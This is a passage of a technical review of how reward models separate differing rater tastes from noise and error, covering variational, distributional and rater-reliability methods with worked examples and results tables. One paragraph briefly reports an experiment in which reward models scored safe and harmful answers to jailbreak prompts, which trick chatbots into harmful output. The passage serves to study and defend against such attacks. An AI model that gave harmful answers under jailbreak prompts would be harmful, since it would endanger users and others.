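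Agreed pairs explain why the pooled model improved, but they don't fully explain why VPL lost its advantage. If VPL had also predicted 77% of the agreed pairs correctly, and 74.75% of the others as it did originally, it would have scored about 76%. Agreed pairs do make VPL's task harder in both ways Kim and Kim describe. Perhaps only four or five of the eight context labels can help identify the rater's type, and the reward model can predict more labels from the text alone. The studies also used different language models, and the original study had no penalty for moving away from the prior. Even the swap-guided method beat the pooled model by only about one point on the later two-type data, so it too missed most of the planted difference.

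### Ignoring raters and encoding accidents

VPL was first tested on robot tasks as well as language, and it can also fail to distinguish between raters on robot tasks. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a single reward model in six simulated settings, and VPL was never more than half a point better. A rival method with the same information about who gave each label scored between 78% and 100%, so the raters did differ in ways that a model could learn.

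In one of these settings, one simulated user wanted a robot to open a microwave and another wanted it to move a kettle. Over five runs, VPL's accuracy averaged 63% for the first user and 38% for the second, and both figures varied by about 39 points from run to run. The average over the two users stayed within about a point of 50% because accuracy for one user rose as accuracy for the other fell, as would happen if both received the same reward function.

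Kalra and colleagues also report posterior collapse in two tasks, but they use the term for an encoder that began to output invalid numbers, not for a vector that is ignored. They avoided the invalid outputs by shortening the context, in one task to a single pair, which gave VPL very little data from which to infer a rater's taste.

The opposite failure is to treat chance patterns in the context labels as taste. Suppose an encoder has learned from two camps of raters, one preferring long answers and the other short ones, who each follow their taste 80% of the time. If a coin flipper then labels eight pairs, at least six of the labels will favour the same length 29% of the time. When that happens, an ideal encoder for this population would place the coin flipper in the matching camp with at least 99.6% confidence, because its training data contained nobody without a taste. Its narrow output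 distribution reflects certainty about which known kind of rater this is, without allowing for the possibility that the rater is of no known kind.

A rater whose taste was absent from the training data can also mislead the encoder. In a task with four possible goals, Kalra and colleagues trained VPL on users who wanted three of them and tested it on a user who wanted the fourth. VPL predicted 0%, 33%, 36% or 100% of the new user's choices correctly, depending on which goal they left out.

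Both failures become more likely when labels are scarce, as in federated learning, where each person's labels stay on their own device and a server combines the locally trained models. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that with so few local labels, the penalty for leaving the prior outweighs the gain in prediction. They replace the fixed prior with a weighted mixture of other users' distributions, so a user's distribution can move towards those of similar people with little penalty. They also pull each user's vector towards one of two perpendicular reference vectors. For one of their two language models, they hid the text-based part of the prediction in half the training steps, so the model had to rely on the user's vector.

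In their experiment, half the simulated users had only comparisons about helpfulness and half had only comparisons about harmlessness. GPT-4o then judged language models trained on the learned rewards against a fixed baseline. For users in the training data, a plain federated version of VPL had win rates of 56% on helpfulness and 84% on harmlessness. Both were higher than those of two pooled methods, so VPL had not collapsed completely. For new users, its win rates fell to 49% and 75%, about the same as the pooled methods on helpfulness and worse on harmlessness. The encoder had apparently learned something about the training users that didn't apply to others. The win rates of Koo and colleagues' own method fell by only two or three points.

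It is less clear that their vectors represent tastes. Pulling users towards two reference vectors will produce two groups whether or not people fall into two groups. The comparisons about harmlessness also come from different conversations, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, so an encoder could separate the groups by subject. In the paper's equations, a user's vector adds fixed amounts to the scores of the options "A" and "B", regardless of what the answers contain. Such a vector can represent a habit of choosing the first option, but not a taste for harmless answers.

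Varying the context is one protection against accidents. Poddar and colleagues paired each training label with four or eight different samples of the same rater's other labels, and found this essential with larger datasets and more users. It stops the reward model from relying on one combination of context pairs, although it can't help if all of a rater's pairs share a subject. A stronger penalty for leaving the prior would also make the encoder's estimates less confident when they are based on only a few labels. But on the four-type data, VPL's predictions already didn't depend on the rater at the weakest penalty that Kim and Kim tried.

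## Can a reward with a mean and a spread separate disagreement from noise?

Distributional reward models predict a range of rewards for each answer without representing raters, so unlike variational preference learning, they can learn from anonymous labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two of these models, which they called distributional preference learning, to deal with hidden context such as a rater's identity.

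### How a pooled model ranks answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average share of the votes against the alternatives. They assume unlimited labels, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

In one of their examples, 60% of people value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer B is valued at 3 by 90% and at 1 by the rest, and everyone values answer C at 2. The average value is 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. A wins 60% of the votes against each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 90% against C, an average of 65%. The pooled model therefore ranks B first, although the majority and the average value both favour A.

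An answer's Borda count also equals its average percentile rank when each person ranks all the answers by their own rewards. It therefore uses the order of a person's preferences but mostly discards their strength. This is why the hypothetical admissions chatbot learns not to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of its users are well off, and mentioning the grant makes each of them worse off by 1 and each of the others better off by 10. The average gain from mentioning it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out.

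Pooling ratings still ranks answers by their average reward if hidden context disturbs every answer's reward independently and in the same way, as lapses of attention might. Income doesn't act this way, because it matters far more for answers about grants than for answers about essay deadlines.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that anonymous comparisons cannot always reveal the ranking by average reward, a result Shirali and colleagues later proved too. This limit also applies to distributional models.

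### Two ways to predict a spread

The first model predicts a bell curve for each answer, with mean μ and standard deviation s. It treats a choice between A and B as one random draw from each curve, and the higher draw wins. The penalty for a label that favours A is

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, the predicted share choosing A is 84%. Raising both variances to 2 lowers it to 69%.

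The second model is categorical. It assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced rewards between 0 and 1, then calculates the chance that A's draw is higher than B's, counting ties as half. Unlike a bell curve, this distribution can put half its probability at each end.

To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt a measure from regression:

$$r^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\text{average of } s^2}.$$

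The numerator of r² is the variance of the predicted means across answers. An r² near 1 means the text explains most of the variation in reward, and a low value means much of that variation comes from hidden context.

### The helpful and harmless experiment

To test this, the researchers needed a dataset with a known hidden context. They used HH-RLHF, in which raters judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. The prompts often revealed which standard applied, since many in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

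| Training labels | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the standards lowered r² in both models. But a single r² value isn't enough to identify a conflict, because the categorical model scored 0.53 on harmlessness alone and the other model scored the same on the mixture. Part of the difference between the models may come from a small bonus for spread-out distributions, which the researchers added to stabilise the categorical model's training.

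Pure noise lowers r² too. Suppose there are only two answers, with equal spreads, and 84% of raters choose A, which gives a fitted r² of 0.33. If coin flips replace half the labels, A's share falls to 67% and r² to 0.09, although nobody's taste has changed. We know why r² fell in the experiment because the researchers built the conflict into the data.

They also tried using the spread to resist jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They collected 187 pairs of answers to such prompts, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. The risk-averse versions in the table score an answer by its 1% quantile, the value its reward should exceed 99% of the time.

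| Reward model | Training labels | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

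When answers were scored by the mean, both distributional models gave the harmful answer a higher score more often than the standard model did, so the whole improvement came from penalising spread. For a bell curve, the 1% quantile is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, so a harmful answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 scores about −1.5, while a safe answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores about −0.2.

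This works because harmful but helpful answers are the ones where the two standards conflict. The same rule would make the Pell Grant problem worse. Mentioning the grant is worth −1 to most students and 10 to the rest, so its 1% quantile is −1. Leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone, so a risk-averse model would leave it out even if it had learned the true distribution.

### Why a wide spread is not taste

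Hidden context includes a rater's random error, so the predicted spread does too. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, a person has a fixed value for each answer, and every comparison adds fresh, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. If all raters were like this and had the same tastes, a correct mean-and-variance model would still give every answer a spread of 1. The researchers present the method as a way to detect inconsistent feedback, and recommend that developers read the flagged answers to find out why people were inconsistent.

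The spread also describes the answer rather than any individual rater, so even a spread caused entirely by taste wouldn't show which raters like the answer. This is why a distributional model scored about 50% in the two-rater test of variational preference learning.

These models can also miss real differences in taste, because they draw the two answers' rewards independently, as if different people had judged A and B. Suppose A and B are both long, and A is slightly better. Half the raters love long answers and value A at 5 and B at 4. The other half hate them and value A at −4 and B at −5. Everyone chooses A, so the labels don't reveal this population's strongest disagreement, which is over length. But if we draw the rewards independently, A wins only 75% of the time, because a quarter of the draws pair a 4 for B from someone who loves long answers with a −4 for A from someone who hates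 them. A model that knew the true distribution of rewards for each answer would therefore mispredict the labels, and training on unanimous labels pushes it towards narrower spreads.

### Fixing the scale with two thresholds

Even if we accept independent draws, comparisons do not determine the size of the spread. A mean gap of 1 with variances of 0.5 each gives a choice probability of Φ(1), or 84%. So does a gap of 2 with variances of 2 each. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number never changes a choice probability. A Bradley–Terry model avoids this problem because its noise has a fixed size.

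Such a rescaling changes neither the ranking by mean nor the value of r², so this ambiguity is fairly mild on its own. Other ambiguities are worse. Votes on a single pair of answers can determine at most the sum of the two variances, so they can't show which answer divides people. If every vote splits evenly, equal means fit the data perfectly with any variances, so the model could assign a wide or a narrow spread whether the raters are flipping coins or divided into two equal camps.

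Fang and colleagues add a second kind of label. For each answer, two yes-or-no labels record whether its reward reaches a low threshold τ₁ and a higher threshold τ₂, much like sorting answers into bad, normal and good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of reaching them. Under the bell-curve model,

$$q_k=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\tau_k}{s}\right),\qquad k=1,2.$$

Applying the inverse of Φ to each probability gives z₁ and z₂, and the two equations have exactly one solution:

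$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad \mu=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

With thresholds of −1 and 1, if an answer reaches the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the spread s is 2 and the mean μ is 1. If it reaches the lower one 98% of the time and the higher one still 50%, z₁ is about 2, so μ is still 1 but s falls to about 1.

The researchers also prove that the estimates approach the true means and spreads as data accumulates, at a rate limited by the smaller of the two datasets. The rate is slow when rewards depend on many features. For a reasonably smooth function of ten features, halving the error takes about 128 times as much data. In a simulation that matched the model's assumptions, the method recovered both the means and the spreads, while the same model without thresholds did not.

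Existing preference datasets rarely contain such threshold labels, so for their tests on real data, Fang and colleagues scored every answer with either an existing reward model, Skywork, or one of two DeepSeek language models. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and training labels from MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 73.2% for the plain mean-and-variance model to 82.1% with Skywork's thresholds.

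Most of that gain probably has little to do with identification. Fixing the scale cannot change which of two answers has the higher mean, so it cannot by itself make predictions more accurate. But the threshold labels also carry information from Skywork about which answers are good, and Skywork alone scores 93.1% on the same test. The experiments didn't include the natural comparison, a Bradley–Terry model that also learned from Skywork's scores. The new models did more than copy their source, since one trained on HelpSteer3 with thresholds from a DeepSeek model scored 83.8%, compared with 81.7% for the DeepSeek model itself. Results were mixed on PPE Preference, a benchmark of human choices. After training on MultiPref, the plain Bradley–Terry model scored 59.3%, and the version with thresholds from the DeepSeek model scored 58.2%.

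The remedy still leaves taste and error mixed. If half of people's judgements put an answer above the higher threshold, half of people may always like it, or everyone may like it half the time, and q₂ is the same in both cases. The tests on real data are even further from measuring taste. A single automatic scorer supplied all the threshold labels and gave each answer one score, so the labels contain no disagreement between people. To the extent that these labels affect the spread, the spread reflects how hard the score is to predict from the text.

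### Finding the pairs that split real raters

Zhang and colleagues tested distributional models against the actual disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They first looked at conventional reward models, including one trained to predict aggregated helpfulness ratings on HelpSteer2. The ratings it predicted for the two answers in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when no rater opposed the majority. The average gap was still 1.34 points when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, and it was 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie.

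Their own mean-and-variance model changes the training in two ways. First, it uses graded labels. A reward difference below 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. These cut-offs fix the scale as Fang and colleagues' thresholds do, but they apply to the difference between answers and use labels from people. They also assume that all raters mean the same thing by "significantly better".

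The second change is to let the two rewards move together. The variance of their difference becomes

$$s_A^2+s_B^2-2\rho\,s_A s_B,$$

where the correlation ρ is the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant. This helps with near-identical answers but not with the two long answers above, since every rater there has a slight preference for A and nobody reports a tie.

The researchers measured how well each model's disagreement score picks out pairs with significantly opposed preferences. A detection score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 would mean that all of these pairs rank above all the others.

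| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, independent | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, graded and correlated | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted distribution of 1–5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The independent model, the researchers' version of Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, was more than ten points less accurate than the Bradley–Terry model, a loss that didn't appear in the original experiment. The graded model avoided this loss and detected disagreement better. But even the best detection score, 0.648, means that a random split pair ranks above a random non-split pair only about 65% of the time.

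The detection score also mixes pairs on which people want opposite things with pairs whose answers are so alike that nobody has a real preference. For the mean-and-variance models, it flags a pair when the spreads are wide compared with the gap between the means, which can happen in either case. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, examined 150 pairs from six preference datasets and judged that in 26 of them the two answers were paraphrases of each other. Votes on such pairs may split only because raters have to pick one.

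Zhang and colleagues list refusals as a cause of disagreement, along with style, unclear prompts and mistakes. In a fifth of the sampled MultiPref disagreements, both answers were refusals but were worded differently. A model gets the same credit on the detection test for finding a pair that divides raters over tone as for finding one where half of them missed a false claim.

### Are several peaks better evidence?

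A bell curve has only one peak, so it can't distinguish an answer that half of people love and half hate from one that people rate all over the scale. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) remove this restriction in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Their model starts from random numbers and turns them into rewards over ten refinement steps, guided by an embedding of the prompt and answer. Repeating this from 32 random starts gives 32 sampled rewards, whose distribution can have any number of peaks. The version they compared with human disagreement learned from 569,000 examples with ratings on up to 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and coherence, rather than from choices between answers.

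The researchers compared these samples with HelpSteer2's repeated human ratings, which run from 0 to 4. The table shows how often the model's predicted rewards had several peaks.

| Human ratings of the answer | Several peaks, helpfulness | Several peaks, correctness |
|---|---|---|
| At most one point apart | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| At least two points apart | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| Both low and high ratings | 63.2% | 62.0% |

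So the predicted peaks track disagreement, but loosely. About 43% of answers had helpfulness ratings at least two points apart. Based on the rates in the table, that share is about 53% among answers with several predicted peaks and 35% among the rest.

Wang and colleagues also measured how closely the predicted distributions matched the human ones. They compared the model with a baseline that used the same overall distribution for every answer. For helpfulness, the model was closer to the human distributions on all three distance measures. For correctness, it was closer on one and further away on two. The sampling settings may also affect the peaks. By default, the model amplifies the text's influence on each sample sevenfold, which improves its ranking of answers but means the samples no longer follow the learned distribution exactly.

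Two peaks in a distribution can reasonably be treated as evidence of differing tastes. Many small, independent errors tend to produce a single peak, whereas two groups with very different tastes produce two. A wide spread fits either explanation, but a second peak rules out the simplest kind of noise.

It doesn't rule out error in general, though. If some raters notice that a medical answer gives a dangerous dose and others don't, their ratings will form two groups as clearly as if they disagreed about humour. The figures in the correctness column are almost the same as those for helpfulness, and if correctness were purely a matter of fact, most of its peaks would reflect mistakes. But Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which raters' judgements of correctness agreed almost perfectly with their judgements of overall quality, so taste may have affected the correctness ratings too.

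With few raters, gaps in the ratings can also appear by chance. Suppose three people independently rate an answer 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. That distribution has one peak, at 2. Yet about 9% of the time, the three ratings include both a 1 and a 3 but no 2, so the raters look like two camps. HelpSteer2 has only three to five raters per answer.

Real differences in taste often produce ratings with only one peak. If two equally large camps each give ratings that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, their combined ratings have two peaks only when the camps' averages are more than 2 points apart, which is half of HelpSteer2's scale. Tastes that vary continuously, like a mild liking for detail, may never produce a second peak.

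Peaks are even weaker evidence of disagreement when the model learns from comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained a second version on preference labels, which contain no ratings, so they gave the preferred answer in each pair a target reward of 0.5 and the rejected one −0.5. Suppose everyone has the same taste and chooses A over B with probability 0.7. A's target is then 0.5 in about 70% of labels and −0.5 in the rest, so the targets form two peaks even though nobody's taste differs.

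Peaks would be much stronger evidence of disagreement if each person's scores fell in the same peak when they judged the answer again, or judged similar answers. A diffusion reward model can't show whether this happens, because it is trained only on answers and their scores, with no record of who gave each score.

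## How can unreliable or mistaken judgement be told apart from taste?

When a dataset records who gave each label, a model can estimate how reliable each rater is as well as what they like. The simplest way is to give rater i a personal scale λ_i in the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P_i(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\lambda_i\,[\,r_i(A)-r_i(B)\,]\big).$$

At a scale of zero, the rater is equally likely to choose either answer, while at a very large scale, the rater almost always chooses the one with the higher reward.

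### Strength of feeling and consistency

A rater's choices identify only the scale multiplied by the reward gap. A rater with a gap of 2 and a scale of 0.5 chooses A with probability σ(1), or 0.73, and so does a rater with a gap of 1 and a scale of 1. Having each of them judge the pair a hundred times would measure the 0.73 more precisely but wouldn't separate the scale from the gap. The weights in a rater vector contain the same product.

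Scale doesn't change the ratio between a rater's weights. Suppose a rater's reward rises by 2 for each useful example in an answer and falls by 1 for every 100 words, so one more example makes up for 200 extra words. At a scale of 0.5, a model would estimate weights of 1 and −0.5, which imply the same trade-off. Hess (2026) makes this point about travellers in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space*. If income multiplies all of a person's weights by the same factor, it doesn't change how much they would pay to save an hour.

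A model can therefore learn which answers a rater prefers without learning how strongly they feel. This is enough to serve one person, but not to average preferences across several people. Suppose a careful rater with a scale of 2 prefers A by 1, and two hurried raters with scales of 0.5 each prefer B by 1. The true average gap is 1/3 in favour of B. Multiplying each rater's gap by their scale gives 2, −0.5 and −0.5, which average 1/3 in favour of A.

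A rater with a low estimated scale isn't necessarily careless, either. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, describe scale as the influence of the factors in the model relative to everything left out. So a taste that the features miss, like the taste for humour in the earlier example, lowers a rater's estimated scale.

### The dispute in choice econometrics

Economists who study choices between products, treatments and travel routes have argued about scale for decades. Their usual model, the mixed logit, gives each person a set of weights drawn from a population distribution, often a bell curve. Some of them suspected that much of the variation it found was really variation in consistency. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, built a model with room for both. Person n's weight on feature k is

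$$\beta_{nk}=s_n b_k+\big[\gamma+(1-\gamma)s_n\big]e_{nk},$$

where b_k is the population's average weight, e_nk is the person's deviation from it, and s_n is the person's scale, which is always positive. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the scale also multiplies the deviation. If γ is 0, the scale multiplies everything, as in the formula above.

The researchers compared models on ten surveys, on topics from medical tests to pizza delivery. In all ten, a model with varying scale scored best on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Such models better described people who chose almost at random and people who nearly always decided by a single feature.

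In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose answer no. Multiplying a bell-curve weight by a varying scale gives a more flexible distribution with longer tails, which may fit the data better even if everyone is equally consistent. They illustrate this with 17,020 choices that 2,197 people in Denmark made between routes differing in time and cost. The log-likelihood in the table measures fit, and values closer to zero are better.

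| Distribution of the weights on time and cost | Separate scale for each person | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curves, correlated | No | −9,654 |
| Bell curves, correlated | Yes | −9,347 |
| Log-normal, correlated | No | −9,327 |
| Log-normal, independent | Yes | −9,326 |

When the weights follow bell curves, adding a scale improved the fit by 307 units, but this is weaker evidence that people differ in consistency than it seems. A log-normal weight multiplied by a log-normal scale is still log-normal, so in the last two rows the scale adds no flexibility beyond what correlation already provides. Those two models have the same number of parameters and fit equally well, although one has no separate scale and in the other the scale accounts for about 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the weight on time and 61% for cost. The choices therefore give no reason to prefer either account.

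Correlated tastes can replace a varying scale in the model because either can make all of a person's weights large or small together. In an example from Hess and Train, buyers who respond strongly to rebates on appliances also respond strongly to low-interest loans. If the two weights have a correlation of 0.3, we can't tell from the choices how much of it comes from scale. Mixture models that allow several scales within each type have the same problem.

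In *Key Issues and Potential Solutions for Understanding Health Care Preference Heterogeneity*, the health economists Groothuis-Oudshoorn, Flynn and colleagues defend modelling scale, though they concede that the confusion between scale and taste is "perfect". They argue that a model that assumes equal consistency can give biased estimates of taste, and they propose using a second source of data. Suppose the same rater judges answers in a quiet hour and in a rushed one, and her estimated weights fall from 2 and −1 to 1 and −0.5. If her tastes stayed the same, her scale has halved. We can then tell how her consistency changed, but still not how strongly she feels.

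Hess and Rose also accept that outside measurements can help, such as how engaged people were with the survey, but they warn that a measurement may capture something other than what it is meant to. A rater who decides quickly may be careless, or may find the choice easy because she feels strongly about it.

### Judging raters by a common standard

Reliability models avoid this problem by assuming that raters share a standard, and treating departures from it as error. A crowdsourced version of the Bradley–Terry model gives everyone the same rewards and gives each rater a quality q_i, the probability of reporting a judgement the right way round:

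$$P_i(A\succ B)=q_i\,\sigma(d)+(1-q_i)\,\sigma(-d),$$

where d is the shared reward gap. If d is 2.20, a rater with a quality of 1 chooses A 90% of the time, a rater with a quality of 0.5 does so half the time, and a rater with a quality of 0 does so 10% of the time. The model learns nothing about the answers from raters at 0.5. For raters below 0.5, it reverses the evidence, so their votes for B count in favour of A.

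Quality and scale describe different kinds of unreliability, which can be told apart on easy pairs. On a pair with a gap of 1, a rater with a scale of 0.5 and a rater with a quality of 0.76 both choose the better answer 62% of the time. On a pair with a gap of 5, the first rater chooses it 92% of the time and the second only 76%, because the second rater's misclicks are as common on easy pairs as on hard ones. This comparison works only if the two raters have the same rewards.

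Developers can't tell from the labels alone which raters tend to pick the better response, because reversing the sign of every reward and replacing every q_i with 1 − q_i leaves the probability of every label unchanged. They therefore assume that most raters are reliable.

### Inferring attention from which model wins

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate reliability for chatbot users who occasionally see two answers and click the one they prefer. Companies can't easily check these labels with test questions or repeats, because users write their own prompts and have no obligation to answer twice. The researchers' solution is to take the two answers from different language models, one of them stronger. If p(x) is the share of the population that prefers the stronger model's answer to prompt x, user j chooses it with probability

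$$\tfrac12+\eta_j\big(p(x)-\tfrac12\big).$$

A user's attentiveness η_j ranges from 0, for someone who chooses by coin flip, to 1, for someone who chooses as a random member of the population would. Averaged over prompts, the user picks the stronger model with probability ½ + η_j(μ − ½), where μ is that model's overall win rate. If μ is 0.7, a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of 0.5. Developers can use expectation-maximisation to estimate how attentiveness varies across users, then keep only the labels of attentive users.

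Suppose half of users are fully attentive and half flip coins. A user who splits ten choices evenly between two models has a 70% chance of being a coin flipper, and one who splits fifty evenly has a 99% chance. But the calculation uses only which model won each comparison, not the prompts or answers. A user who always prefers the shorter answer would therefore seem just as likely to be a coin flipper if each model wrote the shorter answer half the time.

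The win rate μ can be confused with attentiveness. Cai and Li point out that a win rate of 0.6 with fully attentive users produces the same labels as a win rate of 1 with users whose attentiveness is 0.2. They suggest using prior knowledge to rule out extreme win rates, or having experts label a few tens of examples. With 50 expert labels and a measured win rate of 0.7, the 95% margin of error is about 13 points, so the estimated attentiveness of the user at 60% could be anything from 0.3 to 1. Using expert labels also assumes that experts and users have the same tastes.

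### A separate standard for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, relax the assumption of one standard for everybody. Their model is for labelling tasks such as detecting hate speech, but it would apply equally to labels that say "A is better" or "B is better". It needs to know each annotator's group, for example from a questionnaire, and it assumes that every item has one correct label per group. An annotator in group k labels item i in two steps:

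1. With probability θ, the annotator's competence, they give their group's correct label.
2. Otherwise they "spam", drawing a label from a personal distribution that ignores the item.

The fitting procedure estimates the groups' labels and the annotators' competence together. If annotators from one group consistently disagree with the rest, the model can give that group a different correct label instead of lowering its estimate of their competence.

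The researchers tested this on simulated data with 150 annotators, 20% of them in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied how often the groups truly disagreed and raised the average rate of spam from 0 to 25%. Across all runs, NUTMEG's estimates of competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model with a single correct label per item. More spam lowered NUTMEG's accuracy on the minority's labels by an average of 4.22%.

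NUTMEG was always less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because the minority's labels were sparse. With five labels per item, about a third of items would have no label from the minority and another 41% would have only one. A single dissenting label, or no label at all, is little evidence of whether the minority disagrees with the majority. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement when the groups rarely disagreed and underestimated it when they almost always did.

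The simulated annotators matched the model's central assumption because everyone in a group had the same true opinion. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups vary more, and note that their "spam" covers any departure from the group's label. How much individual taste the model counts as spam therefore depends on how well the groups predict people's judgements. Xu and Jurgens report that demographic groups differ in judging toxic language, but that demographics often explain little on less socially charged tasks. A preference for short answers might not correlate with any of the answers people give on a questionnaire.

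### Correcting for rating habits

Numerical ratings bring another difficulty, because people use the numbers differently. One rater might give two answers 90 and 70 where another gives them 60 and 50, though both agree about which is better. PEBS, the method for which Raj uses the shrinkage formula, models rater u's rating as

$$\text{rating}=a_u+b_u\,r(x,y)+\text{noise}.$$

If the first rater's numbers match the reward exactly, the second has an offset of 15 and a slope of 0.5. The method estimates each rater's offset and slope from some of their ratings, pulls both estimates towards the population average, and leaves the reward model unchanged. On PRISM, this lowered the typical error in predicting held-out ratings by 8.58% compared with using the population's slope for everyone. On PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, it lowered the error by 9.66%.

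These gains show that rating habits are stable enough to predict. They are weaker evidence about taste, because the model gives every rater with a positive slope the same ranking of answers. Someone with different tastes would appear in this model as a rater with a flatter slope and more noise. Slope and noise can be estimated separately from ratings, but not from choices. Even so, a slope of 0.5 may mean that the rater feels less strongly, or only that she avoids extreme numbers.

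Each of these models calls a label an error by comparing it with a different standard:

| Model | Standard | What counts as error |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced Bradley–Terry | One set of rewards for everybody | Disagreeing with it more often than close pairs would explain |
| Attentiveness of users | The population's win rate between two language models | A personal win rate nearer to 50%, or below it |
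| NUTMEG | One correct label per group | Any departure from the group's label |
| PEBS | One set of rewards, after adjusting for offset and slope | Whatever variation remains |

### Reversed raters and minorities of one

Suppose a rater misreads the form and always clicks the answer she likes less. Her probability of choosing A becomes σ(−d) instead of σ(d). A rater with exactly opposite tastes has the same probability on every pair, so no number of such labels can distinguish the two.

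The models treat these labels differently. The crowdsourced Bradley–Terry model gives both raters a quality of 0 and reverses their votes, which is right for the rater who misread the form but badly wrong for the other. In the attentiveness model, attentiveness can't go below zero, so if the raters mostly choose the weaker language model, it treats both as choosing at random, however consistent they are. A model with personal weights learns the opposite tastes for both, and would then give the rater who misread the form the answers she dislikes.

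Raters with completely opposite tastes are probably rare. Someone may dislike the long, friendly answers that most people like, but few people would also prefer nonsense to sense. Including a few pairs in which one answer is gibberish would expose most raters whose choices are reversed. A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer is easier to detect, because she picks the other answer when the same pair is shown in the opposite order.

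A rater whose tastes nobody shares can look like a spammer. Suppose she always prefers the answer with fewer adjectives, and this matches the majority's choice half the time. The crowdsourced model assigns her a quality of 0.5 and gives her ratings no weight. A model with personal weights could predict her choices almost perfectly if its features capture how many adjectives an answer contains.

Putting the rater in a group of her own would not let NUTMEG tell her taste from error, because any label she chose could then be her group's correct label. If she picks the two options equally often, her labels are as probable at a competence of 0 as at a competence of 1. Estimating her competence requires other group members to compare her with, but if they don't share her taste, the model will count that taste as error.

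### Consistent mistakes

A rater who can't check facts and always prefers the more confident answer would score highly on every measure of consistency. She would make the same choice next week, and her past choices predict her future ones.

A small model shows why her labels can't reveal the mistake. Let c be how confident an answer sounds, a how accurate it is, and b how accurate the rater believes it is. Her reward is

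$$u\,c+v\,b,$$

where u is her liking for confidence and v is her liking for accuracy. If she judges accuracy by confidence, b equals c and the reward becomes (u + v)c. Her labels then identify only the sum.

Suppose one rater, with u = 2 and v = 0, likes confident answers, and another, with u = 0 and v = 2, cares only about accuracy. They compare a confident false answer, with c = 1 and a = 0, and a hesitant true one, with c = 0 and a = 1. Both choose the false answer with probability σ(2), or 88%. If they learned which answer was true, b would equal a. The first rater would still choose the false answer 88% of the time, but the second would choose it only 12% of the time.

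Mixtures, personal weights and variational preference learning would all record the same taste for confidence in both raters. Reliability models may do worse, because they measure error by disagreement, and Xu and Jurgens note that true experts may be outnumbered on complex tasks. If most raters believe confident falsehoods, the rater who checks the facts gets the low score. In the crowdsourced Bradley–Terry model, an expert who is outvoted on most pairs could end up with a quality below 0.5, and the model would then treat her correct labels as evidence for the wrong response.

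Surveys about health care contain similar patterns. Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues mention respondents who very consistently chose combinations of outcomes that made no sense, perhaps because they were misinformed. *Exploring heuristics and assessing their impact* (2026) estimates that up to 22% of respondents in a survey about antibiotics used mental shortcuts. Some appeared to look only at the risk of side effects. When the analysis allowed for this group, the estimate of what people would pay for an antibiotic that contributes little to resistance rose by about €15.63 per treatment.

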